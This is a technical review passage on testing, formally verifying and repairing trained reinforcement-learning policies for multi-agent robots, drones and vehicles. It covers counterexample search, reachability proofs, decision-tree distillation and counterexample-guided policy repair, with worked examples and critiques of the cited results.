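When random testing uses up its budget without finding a margin below zero, the developer can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If a policy fails from a fraction q of all starts, N independent random runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, which drops below 5 percent once q exceeds roughly 3/N. After 200 random runs without a failure, the developer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent.

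That rule does not apply to 200 runs of Bayesian optimisation because they are not a random sample. Each start depends on the results of earlier runs, and the search avoids the regions it has removed. A failure rate also requires a probability for each start, but the search has only upper and lower bounds.

The guided runs may still be better evidence than random ones. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a target, using 200 runs per search. Random sampling found no counterexample in three of ten repetitions, while the search with separate models found more counterexamples than random sampling in all ten. A developer who relied on one of those three random searches would have passed a faulty controller. But the advantage of guided runs depends on how well the model fits, and a search that finds no counterexample does not confirm the fit.

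Under stronger conditions, an empty search can verify a policy. Ghosh and colleagues choose their tests with a lower confidence bound for each margin,

l = m − √β σ,

instead of expected improvement. They prove that if the combined lower bound is positive for every allowed start, the policy meets the requirement from all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. To calculate β, the developer must know a constant Bᵢ for each margin that limits how irregular the margin can be. For a neural network in a complicated simulator, there is usually no way to know it. The formula for √β also contains the sum of these constants. If 45 pairwise margins have the same constant, that sum is 45 times as large as for one margin, so the bounds are much wider and the search needs more runs to push them above zero.

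Neither refinement paper applies this test. Both stop when they reach a search budget, so they can miss remaining counterexamples. Gangopadhyay and colleagues retest their repaired policy with 200 runs and find only positive margins, which supports the repair but does not prove the policy safe.

Using several search methods reduces the risk that every search misses the same counterexamples. In experiments on single agents, Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five *fuzzers*, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, and gave each method 12 hours per task. On a two-legged walker, the most productive fuzzer found 11,945 distinct crashes, random testing found 8,026, and the least productive fuzzer found 97. The starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. None of the fuzzers uses Bayesian optimisation, so the ranking does not show how well it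 would have done, but the lack of overlap is still a reason not to rely on a single search.

### Newer tests for teams

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the agents' own reward estimates to decide whether a start is worth simulating. In their setting each agent estimates Q(s, a) from its own observation. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total, so a large disagreement suggests that they may not coordinate well. For a start s, the method, called DisQ, adds up the disagreements over all pairs:

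D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|, summed over i < j.

If one agent expects 100 and the other 20, D is 80. DisQ measures D on 25 starts and sets a threshold that about a tenth of starts exceed. It then simulates only starts whose D is above that threshold.

Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with a genetic search, which creates new starts by mixing and altering those that led to the lowest rewards. They tested the combination on a task in which an agent that cannot move tells another where to go. For separately trained agents, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs (23 percent), compared with 2,691 in 25,000 (11 percent) for the genetic search alone and 1,250 in 25,000 (5 percent) for random testing. In another task, where three agents with a shared network had to spread out over three landmarks, DisQ made random testing less effective. Filtering random starts with it lowered the share of failures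 found from 5.0 to 3.4 percent.

These failures are runs with unusually low reward, not necessarily runs that violate the minimum gap. With two separately trained agents in the landmark task, collisions occurred in 47.6 percent of the failed runs but also in 21.7 percent of the others. A developer who cares about collisions would have to judge each run by its pairwise margin instead, which the method permits. Another problem is that DisQ examines only the start of each run. In the same setting, 22 percent of failures showed a large disagreement at the start, and another 60 percent developed one only later.

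DisQ also does not fit the usual form of MAPPO. Gross and colleagues explain that MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a state instead of each action, and that all agents share this critic, so there is no disagreement between agents to measure. The critic in the multi-agent refinement paper takes one agent's local state as input and could give different values for different agents, but a difference might only reflect what each agent can see.

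Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for a team-wide failure that no pairwise margin captures: runs in which the agents' rewards are very unequal. They measure equality with Jain's index,

(Σ xᵢ)² / (N Σ xᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all rewards are equal. If three agents chase a target and end with −10, −10 and −40 because the last one lagged behind, it is 3,600 / 5,400 = 0.67. The index is known only once a run is over, so a predictor trained on earlier runs helps to rank the candidates, much as the Gaussian process does in Bayesian optimisation. With 18,000 episodes per search, FairTest found on average 221 percent more unfair runs than the strongest competing method. Wang and Xie, like Gross and colleagues, tested agents that choose actions by their Q-values, so it remains open how well either search would work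 on a team trained with MAPPO.

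## Proving that a trained team has no violations

A search that finds no violations may have missed some, but a proof rules them out in every case it covers. For a team, those cases depend on the starting states the proof includes, how many steps it covers and what it assumes the teammates may do.

### Starts, steps and teammates

The starting states usually form a continuous set, such as every hull angle between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, so nobody can test them one by one. The steps can run up to a fixed horizon or continue without limit. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) proved that if the networks and the environment consist of piecewise linear functions, an algorithm can always settle a question with a fixed horizon, given enough time, but no algorithm can settle every question without one.

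Suppose a walking robot must not lean by more than 0.2 radians. At each step, its policy reduces the lean by 0.05, or to zero if the lean is smaller than that, and then a teammate's push through the package adds up to 0.08. A robot that starts upright can lean by 0.08 after one step, 0.11 after two and 0.20 after five. A proof with a horizon of five steps succeeds, although the lean can reach 0.23 after the sixth.

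A proof for all time usually relies on an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no violation, and that the system cannot leave in one step. If pushes add at most 0.04, the leans from 0 to 0.2 are such a set, because the largest lean after the next step is 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19. For the cart that balances a pole, Hosseini and colleagues found an invariant for one of three networks and violations for another, while the third was much harder to decide. They replaced the cart's curved equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations, so the proof applies to the approximated cart.

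The size of the push that a proof must allow for depends on how the developer treats the teammate. If the teammate's motors allow a push of up to 0.08 but its trained network never pushes harder than 0.04, a proof that covers any teammate policy must allow for 0.08, and here it fails. Had it succeeded, it would have stayed valid however the teammate was retrained. A proof for the teammate's actual policy can use 0.04, but the developer must also analyse the teammate's network, and the result, like a test result, applies only to this team. Alternatively, the developer could assume a limit of 0.04 and check separately that the teammate stays within it, which is the idea behind contracts.

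Hosseini and colleagues used the actual policies in their multi-agent test, where two or four agents had to cover the same number of landmarks. The researchers checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. Both properties concern one agent's position, but the calculation included every agent's network. They checked up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The agents were also supposed to avoid collisions, but the researchers did not check that.

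Specifications can also refer to a particular agent's choices. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) considers two aircraft whose neural networks advise the pilots on avoiding each other. One kind of formula in the paper's specification language states that a pilot *can* bring about safety at step k, and another states that safety holds at step k whatever that pilot does. Proving the first kind shows only that a safe way of flying exists, not that a trained policy would choose it.

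### Two networks in one calculation

A proof of a pairwise requirement cannot treat the two agents separately. Suppose two cars at a crossing follow the same policy of going only if the other car is further from the crossing. Analysing each car alone shows that it may go, so combining the two results suggests that both may go at once. That cannot happen, because each car would have to be closer than the other. The proof only works if it derives both cars' observations from the same joint state.

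It therefore needs two copies of the network, a formula for what each car observes, and the motion of both cars. Parameter sharing doesn't remove the need for two copies, because they have the same weights but different inputs. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. An exact solver may have to consider both cases for each unit. A network with two layers of 20 ReLUs has 40 of these choices, or up to 2⁴⁰ combinations. Two copies have 80 choices per step and 800 over ten steps.

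Relative coordinates describe a pair with fewer variables, but they do not necessarily make this calculation smaller. If the networks' outputs also depend on positions on the map, such as each car's destination, the proof must still cover those positions.

### Solvers, bounds and unsafe regions

Marzari and colleagues group the methods for checking a single decision by what they compute. A *solver* takes the network and the negated requirement as constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the requirement holds. *Bound propagation*, a simple form of *reachability* analysis, passes intervals through the network layer by layer to enclose every output it could produce. If the enclosure contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe. Otherwise, the developer can split the inputs into smaller regions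 and try again.

As printed, Marzari and colleagues' reachability definition counts a violation only if the enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set. A partial overlap would then count as safe, although it proves neither safety nor a violation.

An example from Hosseini and colleagues shows why an enclosure can be too wide. A small network with memory receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates a number z that starts at 0:

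z_new = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + z_old).

The inner maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the sum between 0 and 2. Bound propagation treats them as independent, so it allows z to grow by 1 at every step. It can prove z ≤ 2 for the second step but not for the third. z actually stays at 0, because x₂ − x₁ never exceeds x₁ + x₂. An exact solver tracks this connection and proves the requirement. The two cars at the crossing pose the same difficulty, but there the connection is between two networks.

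Hosseini and colleagues combine the methods, using the bounds to find which ReLUs are always active or always inactive for the inputs being checked and leaving the rest to the solver. For a lunar lander whose angle had to stay within π/30 ten steps ahead, this cut the time from 1,392 to 396 seconds.

Other methods *enumerate* the unsafe region, which means mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on the VCAS benchmark, while an approximate method found 90.8 percent of the region in 12.8 seconds. The approximate result is useful for deciding where to retrain, but it does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe, because they still include almost a tenth of the unsafe region.

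Most of this work concerns one network making one decision. Exact solvers have made the most progress with teams, including in the aircraft and landmark examples above. In the landmark test, Hosseini and colleagues needed the solver for every instance. Marzari and colleagues also propose defining a cooperating team as unsafe if at least one agent's policy can violate the requirement by itself. This definition allows the agents to be checked in parallel, but it doesn't catch violations like the one in the crossing example, where going is unsafe only if the other car goes too.

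### Working backwards from a collision

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) analyses both networks together. It first explains why calculating forwards from the start to find all possible positions works badly for collision avoidance. A robot might pass a stationary one on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. The usual forward methods enclose all its later positions in one convex shape, which also contains the space between the two routes, where the stationary robot is. The analysis then cannot rule out a collision, even if the policy never causes one.

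The ReBAR method works back one step from a collision. It represents collisions as a square of relative positions. For each of several directions, a solver searches for the farthest relative position from which the two networks' next actions lead into the square. The results define a polygon that contains every relative position that can precede a collision. If the polygon lies inside the square, two agents can collide only if they are already colliding, so a pair that starts outside the square never collides. The collision-free states are then an inductive invariant.

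For example, two robots face each other on a line and count as colliding when the gap between them is below 1 metre. If each robot moves forward at every step by a quarter of the gap's excess over 1 metre, a gap of 3 metres becomes 2, then 1.5, and never falls below 1, so the test succeeds. If each robot instead moves forward 0.4 metres at every step, the test fails because a gap of 1.5 metres, which is outside the collision set, becomes 0.7, which is inside it.

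Momentum makes the test hard to pass, because cars that have not collided may already be too close to stop in time. A proof needs a smaller invariant that excludes these states by requiring a minimum gap that grows with speed.

Dong and colleagues tried ReBAR on two networks that imitate the collision-avoidance rule reciprocal velocity obstacles. They trained the networks on a million examples until the mean squared error was 0.001. The analysis took about 11 seconds and did not prove the pair safe. With errors of up to 0.5 in the measured positions, collisions remained possible, particularly when agent 2 was to the lower right of agent 1 and their routes to their goals crossed. Simulations confirmed that some of these collisions occur, so closely imitating a safe rule did not guarantee safety. The polygon is still useful in operation, because a 1.4-millisecond check shows whether the present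 state rules out a collision at the next step.

### Proving properties of a smaller model

Another approach is to replace the team with a simpler model that a program can analyse completely. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this before training. In the paper's game, three agents collect flags in a building and try to reach an exit without cameras catching them. The full game has about 820 million states. The simpler model merges states in which the relevant facts are the same and replaces single moves with longer manoeuvres.

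El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans in this model and tested each one with a *model checker*, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a finite model. They used the cameras' highest detection rates to be cautious. Only one plan met all the requirements. The agents then learned the detailed moves with deep reinforcement learning, while a shield blocked any action that departed from the plan.

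The safety requirements applied to single agents or to the whole team, and none applied to pairs. The probability of being caught had to be below 15 percent for agent 1, below 30 percent each for agents 2 and 3, and below 15 percent for all three together. For agent 2, the model checker calculated a probability of 29.7 percent, just under the limit. In tests of the trained networks, the cameras caught agent 2 in 11.8 percent of runs.

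El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that certain properties carry over from the small model to the full game if the agents follow the plan. The shield enforces the plan during training, but nothing forces the networks to follow it afterwards. The evidence for the networks without the shield is 10,000 test runs per policy, which does not prove that violations cannot occur.

### Decision trees in place of networks

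Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, simplify the policies after training instead. Their drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, exchange messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. The method has four stages:

1. Run the trained networks for 1,000 episodes and record 100,000 decisions.
2. For each drone, train a decision tree to predict the network's action from features such as the distance to the nearest target. This is called *distillation*.
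3. Translate the trees and the rules of the grid into a finite probabilistic model.
4. Let the model checker PRISM calculate the probability of each property.

For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of held-out cases, compared with 78.2 percent for trees that received only the drones' raw observations. A tree has about 1,800 decision points, which is still too many to read in full, but the model checker can handle a tree much more easily than a network.

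Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, and the five-drone team met 16 of them, including all five that concern safety:

| Safety property | Kind | Required probability | Trees | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones share a cell | Pairwise | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | Local | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep a minimum separation | Pairwise | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
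| The drones block each other | Team-wide | at most 2% | 0.8% | not given |
| All drones stay in contact | Team-wide | at least 90% | 94.3% | not given |

The other 13 properties require something useful to happen. Most apply to the whole team, such as reaching all three targets, which the trees did with a probability of 43.8 percent instead of the required 50. A few apply only to two drones, such as sharing the effort evenly, or to one, such as changing course after a message.

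A property can be verified here even if some runs violate it. The specification allows 5 percent of runs to break the minimum separation, and according to the trees, 2.8 percent do. The definition of a collision also leaves out drones that swap cells in one step, because they never share a cell. If the five drones started in independently chosen random cells, two of them would share a cell in about 2.5 percent of runs before any drone moved. The figure of 0.3 percent can therefore hold only if the drones start apart or the first moment is not counted.

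To keep the model small, Farooq and Iqbal analyse collisions one pair of drones at a time. The two drones follow their trees, and the others follow a statistical model fitted to 1,000 further runs. This statistical model approximates how the real teammates will fly, rather than allowing them any behaviour. The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

### From the tree back to the network

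A proof about the trees applies to the networks only if the trees and the networks choose the same action in every state that matters. With 97.9 percent agreement, they differ on 21 of every thousand decisions, or about four per drone in a run of 200 steps, and one of these could cause a crash.

Farooq and Iqbal quantify the worst case. If a tree violates a requirement with probability p̂, disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of decisions and acts for H steps, the network's probability is at most

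p̂ + Hε.

For collisions, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to the required 1 percent, the trees would have to agree with the networks in 99.9965 percent of decisions.

They therefore simulated the original networks in 10,000 episodes. For the three safety properties with reported results, the simulated values differed from the trees' values by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and the trees' values were more pessimistic each time. Other properties differed by up to 4.4 points. The safety properties probably differed less because only 7 percent of the disagreements between the trees and the networks arose when another drone was within two cells, while 68 percent arose in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range.

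This is good evidence, though only statistical, that the trees describe the networks' safety well under the tested starting conditions. The simulated networks collided in about two runs out of a thousand, so they violate an absolute ban on collisions. A developer could estimate that rate just as well from the simulation alone, but the trees provide a model that the developer can inspect and recalculate under other assumptions, such as different starting positions.

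### From two agents to many

The requirement that no two agents collide applies to every pair, and Dong and colleagues show when it can be proved one pair at a time. In their model, each network may take the state of the whole team as input, and the calculation for agents 1 and 2 allows agents 3 to n to be anywhere in the permitted region. If every pair passes the test and the agents stay within the region that the proof covers, no collision can follow from a collision-free state, whatever the size of the team.

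The step from pairs to the whole team fails if the proof for a pair assumed that no other agents were present. Suppose two drones always swerve right when they meet, and a developer has proved that this keeps them apart. With a third drone on its right, one of them may swerve left and hit its partner. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the observations that the third drone produces. In some situations, the third drone may leave no safe action.

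Covering all positions of the other agents makes each pair harder to prove safe, but the number of proofs stays manageable. Dong and colleagues timed teams of up to ten agents and needed between 202 and 322 seconds per pair. At 322 seconds each, the 45 pairs in a team of ten would take about four hours on one machine, or minutes if all pairs ran in parallel. They had not trained these agents to avoid each other, so the experiment measures speed and does not provide an example of a large team proved safe.

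Farooq and Iqbal add up the collision probabilities of all pairs to get an upper bound on the team's collision probability. For seven drones, the sum over 21 pairs is 0.41 percent, close to the 0.38 percent in simulation. For ten drones with 0.03 percent per pair, the sum over 45 pairs would be 1.35 percent, which exceeds the limit of 1 percent although each pair is well below it. If every pair had a probability of exactly zero, the sum would be zero for any number of drones.

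Errors add up in the same way. Farooq and Iqbal put the error from the statistical model of the other drones at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or up to 1.68 points for 21 pairs. They write that the total would still be well below 1 percent, but the error alone could exceed 1 percent.

Both methods have to be repeated when the team grows. *Parameterised verification* aims to provide a single proof that covers every team size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that checking a team of that size determines the result for all sizes. If the cutoff were two, a proof for a pair would be enough. The problem is undecidable in general, so they restrict it to a class of systems for which they can establish a cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent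 Systems* (2020) explains that some of these procedures must first check whether the agents' behaviour relates to the environment's in a required way, and that they stop without an answer if it does not.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the idea to identical agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. It covers properties with a fixed horizon. Each agent observes which actions occurred in the last step, but not who took them or how many agents did. In the paper's example, a colony loses health whenever nobody stands guard. One guard has the same effect on the other agents as ten, so a limited number of agents can represent a colony of any size.

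That condition excludes many of the teams for which a minimum gap matters. For example, a car that brakes according to the distance ahead reacts to a particular neighbour's position. Farooq and Iqbal's drones observe how many neighbours they have, and their trees use the number of drones in communication range more often than almost any other feature. In such teams, each additional agent can change what the others do, so a proof for two agents holds for a larger team only if it already allowed for the additional agents.

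## Repairing a single agent's policy

A counterexample shows that a policy fails from some start, but it does not contain the action the agent should have taken instead. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta find better actions by training a second policy on the counterexamples alone. They use it as a reference for correcting the original policy, whose behaviour elsewhere they want to keep. Their method has five steps:

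1. Search for counterexamples with Bayesian optimisation.
2. In each counterexample, find the state where the violation begins.
3. Train a *sub-policy* from the states before it.
4. Update the original policy so that it becomes more likely to take the sub-policy's safe actions in those runs.
5. Search again, and repeat the repair if failures remain.

### Where the repair starts

The paper illustrates the method with a small grid. The agent starts in row 1, column 0, and has to reach row 0, column 3, without entering the cell (1, 1). The trained policy moves along row 1 and enters the forbidden cell on its first move. The repair needs to change only that move, sending the agent up to (0, 0) instead. From there, the original policy takes it safely along row 0 to the goal, and the route still takes four moves.

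The cell (1, 0) is the *saddle state*, which the multi-agent paper by Gangopadhyay and colleagues defines as the last state before the violation. The single-agent paper uses "saddle point" for the first violating state, here (1, 1), but its training also starts before the violation.

One step before a violation, the agent often can no longer avoid it. The car in the earlier braking example needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it chooses an action every tenth of a second, it is 1 metre from the obstacle in the last state before the collision. Eight steps earlier, it was 9 metres away and could still have stopped. The sub-policy can learn to avoid this crash only if some of its training runs start at least that early. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta start from states that precede the violation but give no rule for how far back to start.

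The sub-policy learns with PPO from the reward

R + βφ,

where R is the ordinary reward, φ is the lowest safety margin in the run and β sets the importance of safety. As Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) report in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, they set β to 10. An unsafe run that earns 100 with a margin of −0.5 then scores 95, and a safe run that earns 96 with a margin of 0.2 scores 98, so training favours the safe run. But if the unsafe run had a margin of −0.05, it would score 99.5 and win. The right β therefore depends on the scales of the reward and the margin, and the single-agent paper gives no method for choosing it.

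### Correcting the original policy

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta decided against letting the sub-policy override the original policy in selected states, as a shield would. They argue that an override does not help the original policy learn more rewarding ways to avoid the danger. They also expect it to produce behaviour further from the original, and write that industrial users rarely welcome disruptive changes to a tuned policy. These concerns are plausible, but their experiments do not test an override for comparison.

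They change the original policy's weights instead, using the PPO objective with a different ratio:

λ = π_old(a|s) / π_sub(a|s).

Here π_old is the original network, whose weights change during the update, and π_sub is the sub-policy, which stays fixed. The actions come from the sub-policy, and the update uses only those that belong to runs without a violation. Because these are the actions the original policy should adopt, the advantage is always 1. With ε = 0.2, the objective for one sample is

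min(λ, clip(λ, 0.8, 1.2)) = min(λ, 1.2).

The lower bound of 0.8 has no effect, because the minimum selects λ itself whenever λ is smaller.

Suppose the sub-policy brakes with probability 0.8 in some state and the original policy brakes with probability 0.1. The ratio λ is then 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The objective grows as the original policy becomes more likely to brake, until λ reaches 1.2 at a braking probability of 0.96. In ordinary PPO, the denominator would be the original policy's own probability of 0.1, and the objective would stop growing at a probability of 0.12.

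Clipping here therefore limits how far the policy can overshoot the sub-policy, but it does not keep the policy near its starting point. In the example, it allows a change from 0.1 to 0.96 in a single round of updates.

Removing unsafe samples also affects the result. Let the only other action be accelerating, with a probability of 0.2 under the sub-policy and 0.9 under the original. If the update used both actions, the average ratio would be

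0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.

The average ratio would be 1 for any original policy, because weighting each ratio by π_sub cancels the denominator. The update would therefore favor no action without clipping. Clipping would make it raise the probability of braking to 0.76, after which it would have no further effect on average. If accelerating leads to a crash, the filter removes those samples, and the update keeps raising the probability of braking up to 0.96.

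The correction can also be too weak. The gradient of λ is λ times the gradient of log π_old, so a sample has little influence if the original policy almost never takes the safe action. This matters most for continuous actions. If both policies choose a steering angle from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means 0.5 apart, λ is about 0.000004 at the sub-policy's mean. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients, so the update need not stall. But if the same batch contains samples with λ near 1, those samples will largely determine the direction of the update.

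### Measuring how much the policy changed

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta describe their corrections as local. The update uses only data from the counterexamples, but one network controls the agent in every state, so changing its weights can also alter runs that were already safe.

For the grid example, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta print the weights of a small network before and after the repair. Eight of the 32 weights changed by 0.04 to 0.06, and the other 24 changed by less than 0.002. These changes are small, but they only indirectly measure how much the policy changed, since a slight change in weights can reverse a decision when two actions are almost equally likely.

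For the larger tasks they use a *variation distance*, which compares the states that the two policies visit:

D = (1/n) Σ √(Σₜ |sₜ − s′ₜ|²).

The outer sum covers pairs of runs, one from the original policy and one from the repaired one, and the inner sum covers the steps of each pair. If two three-step runs differ by 0, 0.3 and 0.4 at successive steps, their distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The developer averages over randomly sampled runs and over the counterexamples with their corrected versions. The experiments used n = 1,000.

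The average distance was 1.26 for the cart with the pole, 2.22 for the lunar lander, 10.87 for a pendulum and 11.19 for a two-legged walker. These numbers are hard to interpret because the distance depends on the units and grows with the length of the run and the number of variables, of which the walker has 24. Random starts or randomly sampled actions can also make two runs of the same policy differ, so the developer would need to compare runs of the original policy with each other to know how much of the distance comes from the repair. The average also mixes changes the developer wants, in the counterexamples, with changes in runs that needed no repair. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether the repair was local.

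### Results on four control tasks

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared the refined policy with three policies they trained from scratch with a penalty for violations. One learned from ordinary runs, one from counterexamples only, and one from both. The table gives the number of failures, with training steps in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary runs | Counterexamples only | Both | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
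| Cart with pole | 179 (900,000) | 52 (150,000) | 0 (1 million) | 0 (230,000) |
| Pendulum | 89 (1.6 million) | 102 (850,000) | 0 (1.8 million) | 89 (870,000) |
| Two-legged walker | 45 (7.5 million) | 145 (2.8 million) | 41 (8 million) | 0 (2.82 million) |
| Lunar lander | 42 (1.1 million) | 18 (400,000) | 5 (1.2 million) | 0 (420,000) |

The evidence for refinement is clearest on the walker. The refined policy had no failures, while the policy trained on both kinds of runs had 41. The policy trained only on counterexamples, as the sub-policy is, had 145. The sub-policy is therefore a poor replacement for the whole policy, although an override would use it only in selected states.

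On the pendulum task, the policy must earn a total reward of at least −300, which should stop the pendulum from swinging round twice before it settles. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that a search of 200 runs found no counterexamples for the refined policies, but their table lists 89 for the refined pendulum policy. The table gives the same number for the policy trained on ordinary runs, so this may be a copying error. If the number is correct, the repair failed on a task where training on both kinds of runs removed every failure. The results therefore clearly support refinement on only three of the four tasks.

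Refinement appears to take fewer steps partly because the counts leave out the training of the original policy. If the original lander policy took about 1.1 million steps, like the one trained on ordinary runs, the total would be 1.52 million, compared with 1.2 million for training on both kinds of runs from scratch. Refinement does save steps for a developer who already has a trained policy, which is the case the method is meant for.

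The table has one result per policy, so it does not show how much the outcome would vary if the developer repeated the repair. It also omits the rewards, although one of the method's aims is to keep the reward high. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also test the method on three simulated walking robots. They report correcting between 17 and 36 counterexamples on average, but do not compare the repair with other methods.

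### Other ways to find better actions

Corrections can also come from a safety controller instead of a sub-policy. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) starts with a controller that already overrides unsafe actions. Each override pairs a state with a safe action, and supervised learning adjusts the policy to imitate these actions so that the controller rarely has to intervene. A developer who already has a working safety controller can use this approach, but the quality of the controller's actions limits how well the policy can learn.

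In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) search the environment for safe runs near the states where the agent failed. They add these runs to the training data as demonstrations and test the agent again. In Super Mario Bros. and in grid worlds, this repaired most of the failures they found, whereas additional ordinary training did not make the policies safer. The search needs no expert and no sub-policy, but it must find a safe run close to each failure.

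Learning by trial and error is sometimes too risky, for example when a person is wearing a robotic prosthesis. For such cases, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) proposes supervised learning in two steps. The policy first learns to imitate recorded actions. The repair step then adjusts it by penalising behaviour that learned models predict would violate the safety constraints.

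*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) instead calculates the region of states in which the agent chooses a wrong action. Training runs then start from the corners of this region, penalize unsafe states, and update the agent directly. The corners are a small sample of the region, so the developer still has to check the states between them.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (Baheri, 2023) combines Bayesian optimisation with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. The paper states a theorem that repeated repair converges to a safe policy. However, the proof assumes that the safety margin never falls from one round to the next, which is much of what a developer would want proved. Even with that assumption, the conclusion does not follow, because margins of −1, −0.75, −0.625 and so on, approaching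 −0.5, improve in every round but never reach zero.

### Repairing a safety critic alongside the policy

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, treat repair as a constrained optimisation problem. The repaired policy should earn as much reward as possible over all starts while keeping a margin of at least zero when started from every counterexample found so far. The objective therefore still includes reward from ordinary starts, whereas Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta update the original policy only on counterexamples and measure the side effects afterwards.

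Checking these constraints directly requires a simulation for every trial change to the policy. Gradients calculated through a whole run are also unreliable, because applying the policy many times can make them extremely large. Boetius and Leue therefore use a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the lowest margin in the rest of a run. The optimisation then requires the critic's prediction to be at least zero.

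The critic can mispredict a start's margin. If the true margin is −0.4 but the critic predicts 0.1, the constraint appears to hold and the policy does not change. The method therefore alternates between repairing the critic and repairing the policy. It first trains the critic until it predicts a negative margin for every start that still fails, and then changes the policy until the predictions are no longer negative. It then runs simulations to find any remaining failures, and repeats the cycle until there are none.

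Boetius and Leue describe how this cycle can continue forever. After the first change to the policy, the critic trains on the new policy's failures and may forget the old ones. The policy can then return to its original weights, because the critic no longer rates that behaviour as unsafe. To avoid this, they keep the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

This solution leaves a practical problem, because the same start can be unsafe under the original policy and safe under the repaired one. The paper defines the critic as a function of the state alone, so a trained critic can give only one prediction for both. A critic that also received the action could give the two policies different predictions if they act differently there. A change in the policy could then also alter the prediction directly, through the action.

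If the developer finds counterexamples with a complete verifier, the repaired policy is safe from every allowed start once the outer loop of checking and repair ends, but the loop may not end. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether their method works better in practice than training a sub-policy.

### Training from the failures of a proof

Two methods from November 2026 use an attempted proof to decide what to repair. Both rely on policies that are easier to analyse than ordinary neural networks.

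*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repairs decision trees, which choose actions by comparing state variables with thresholds. A verifier follows sets of states forward until one of them may violate the requirement. The method traces that set back a fixed number of steps (ten for the cart with the pole) and draws starting states from the resulting region. PPO then trains the tree directly, without a sub-policy or safety penalty. Half of the runs start in such regions and half from ordinary starting states. For the cart, the method accepts a new tree only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the current one.

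König and colleagues compared this procedure with a version that used only ordinary starts, to isolate the effect of the counterexamples. For the cart, the original trees were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average. Two rounds with counterexamples raised the average to at least 85.1 steps, and reaching that level without them took ten rounds. The final averages were at least 92.7 steps with counterexamples and at least 85.2 without. No tree was proved safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

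Making the policy safe also lowered the average reward on this task, from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without them. König and colleagues suggest this is because the repair runs ended after 200 steps, whereas the reward counts up to 500. On a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every start, compared with 46 of 60 without them, and the reward rose slightly. The safety requirement there was to reach the goal, so it did not conflict with the reward.

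In their tests, one tree had a nearly perfect average reward, but 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a violation.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid retraining. They argue that retraining changes the policy globally and may introduce new failures, and that repair by fine-tuning does not guarantee progress. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell. When the proof fails in some cell, ReachECO looks for another action with a safe continuation. If none exists, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. For the car that is 1 metre from the obstacle, it would have to go back about eight steps.

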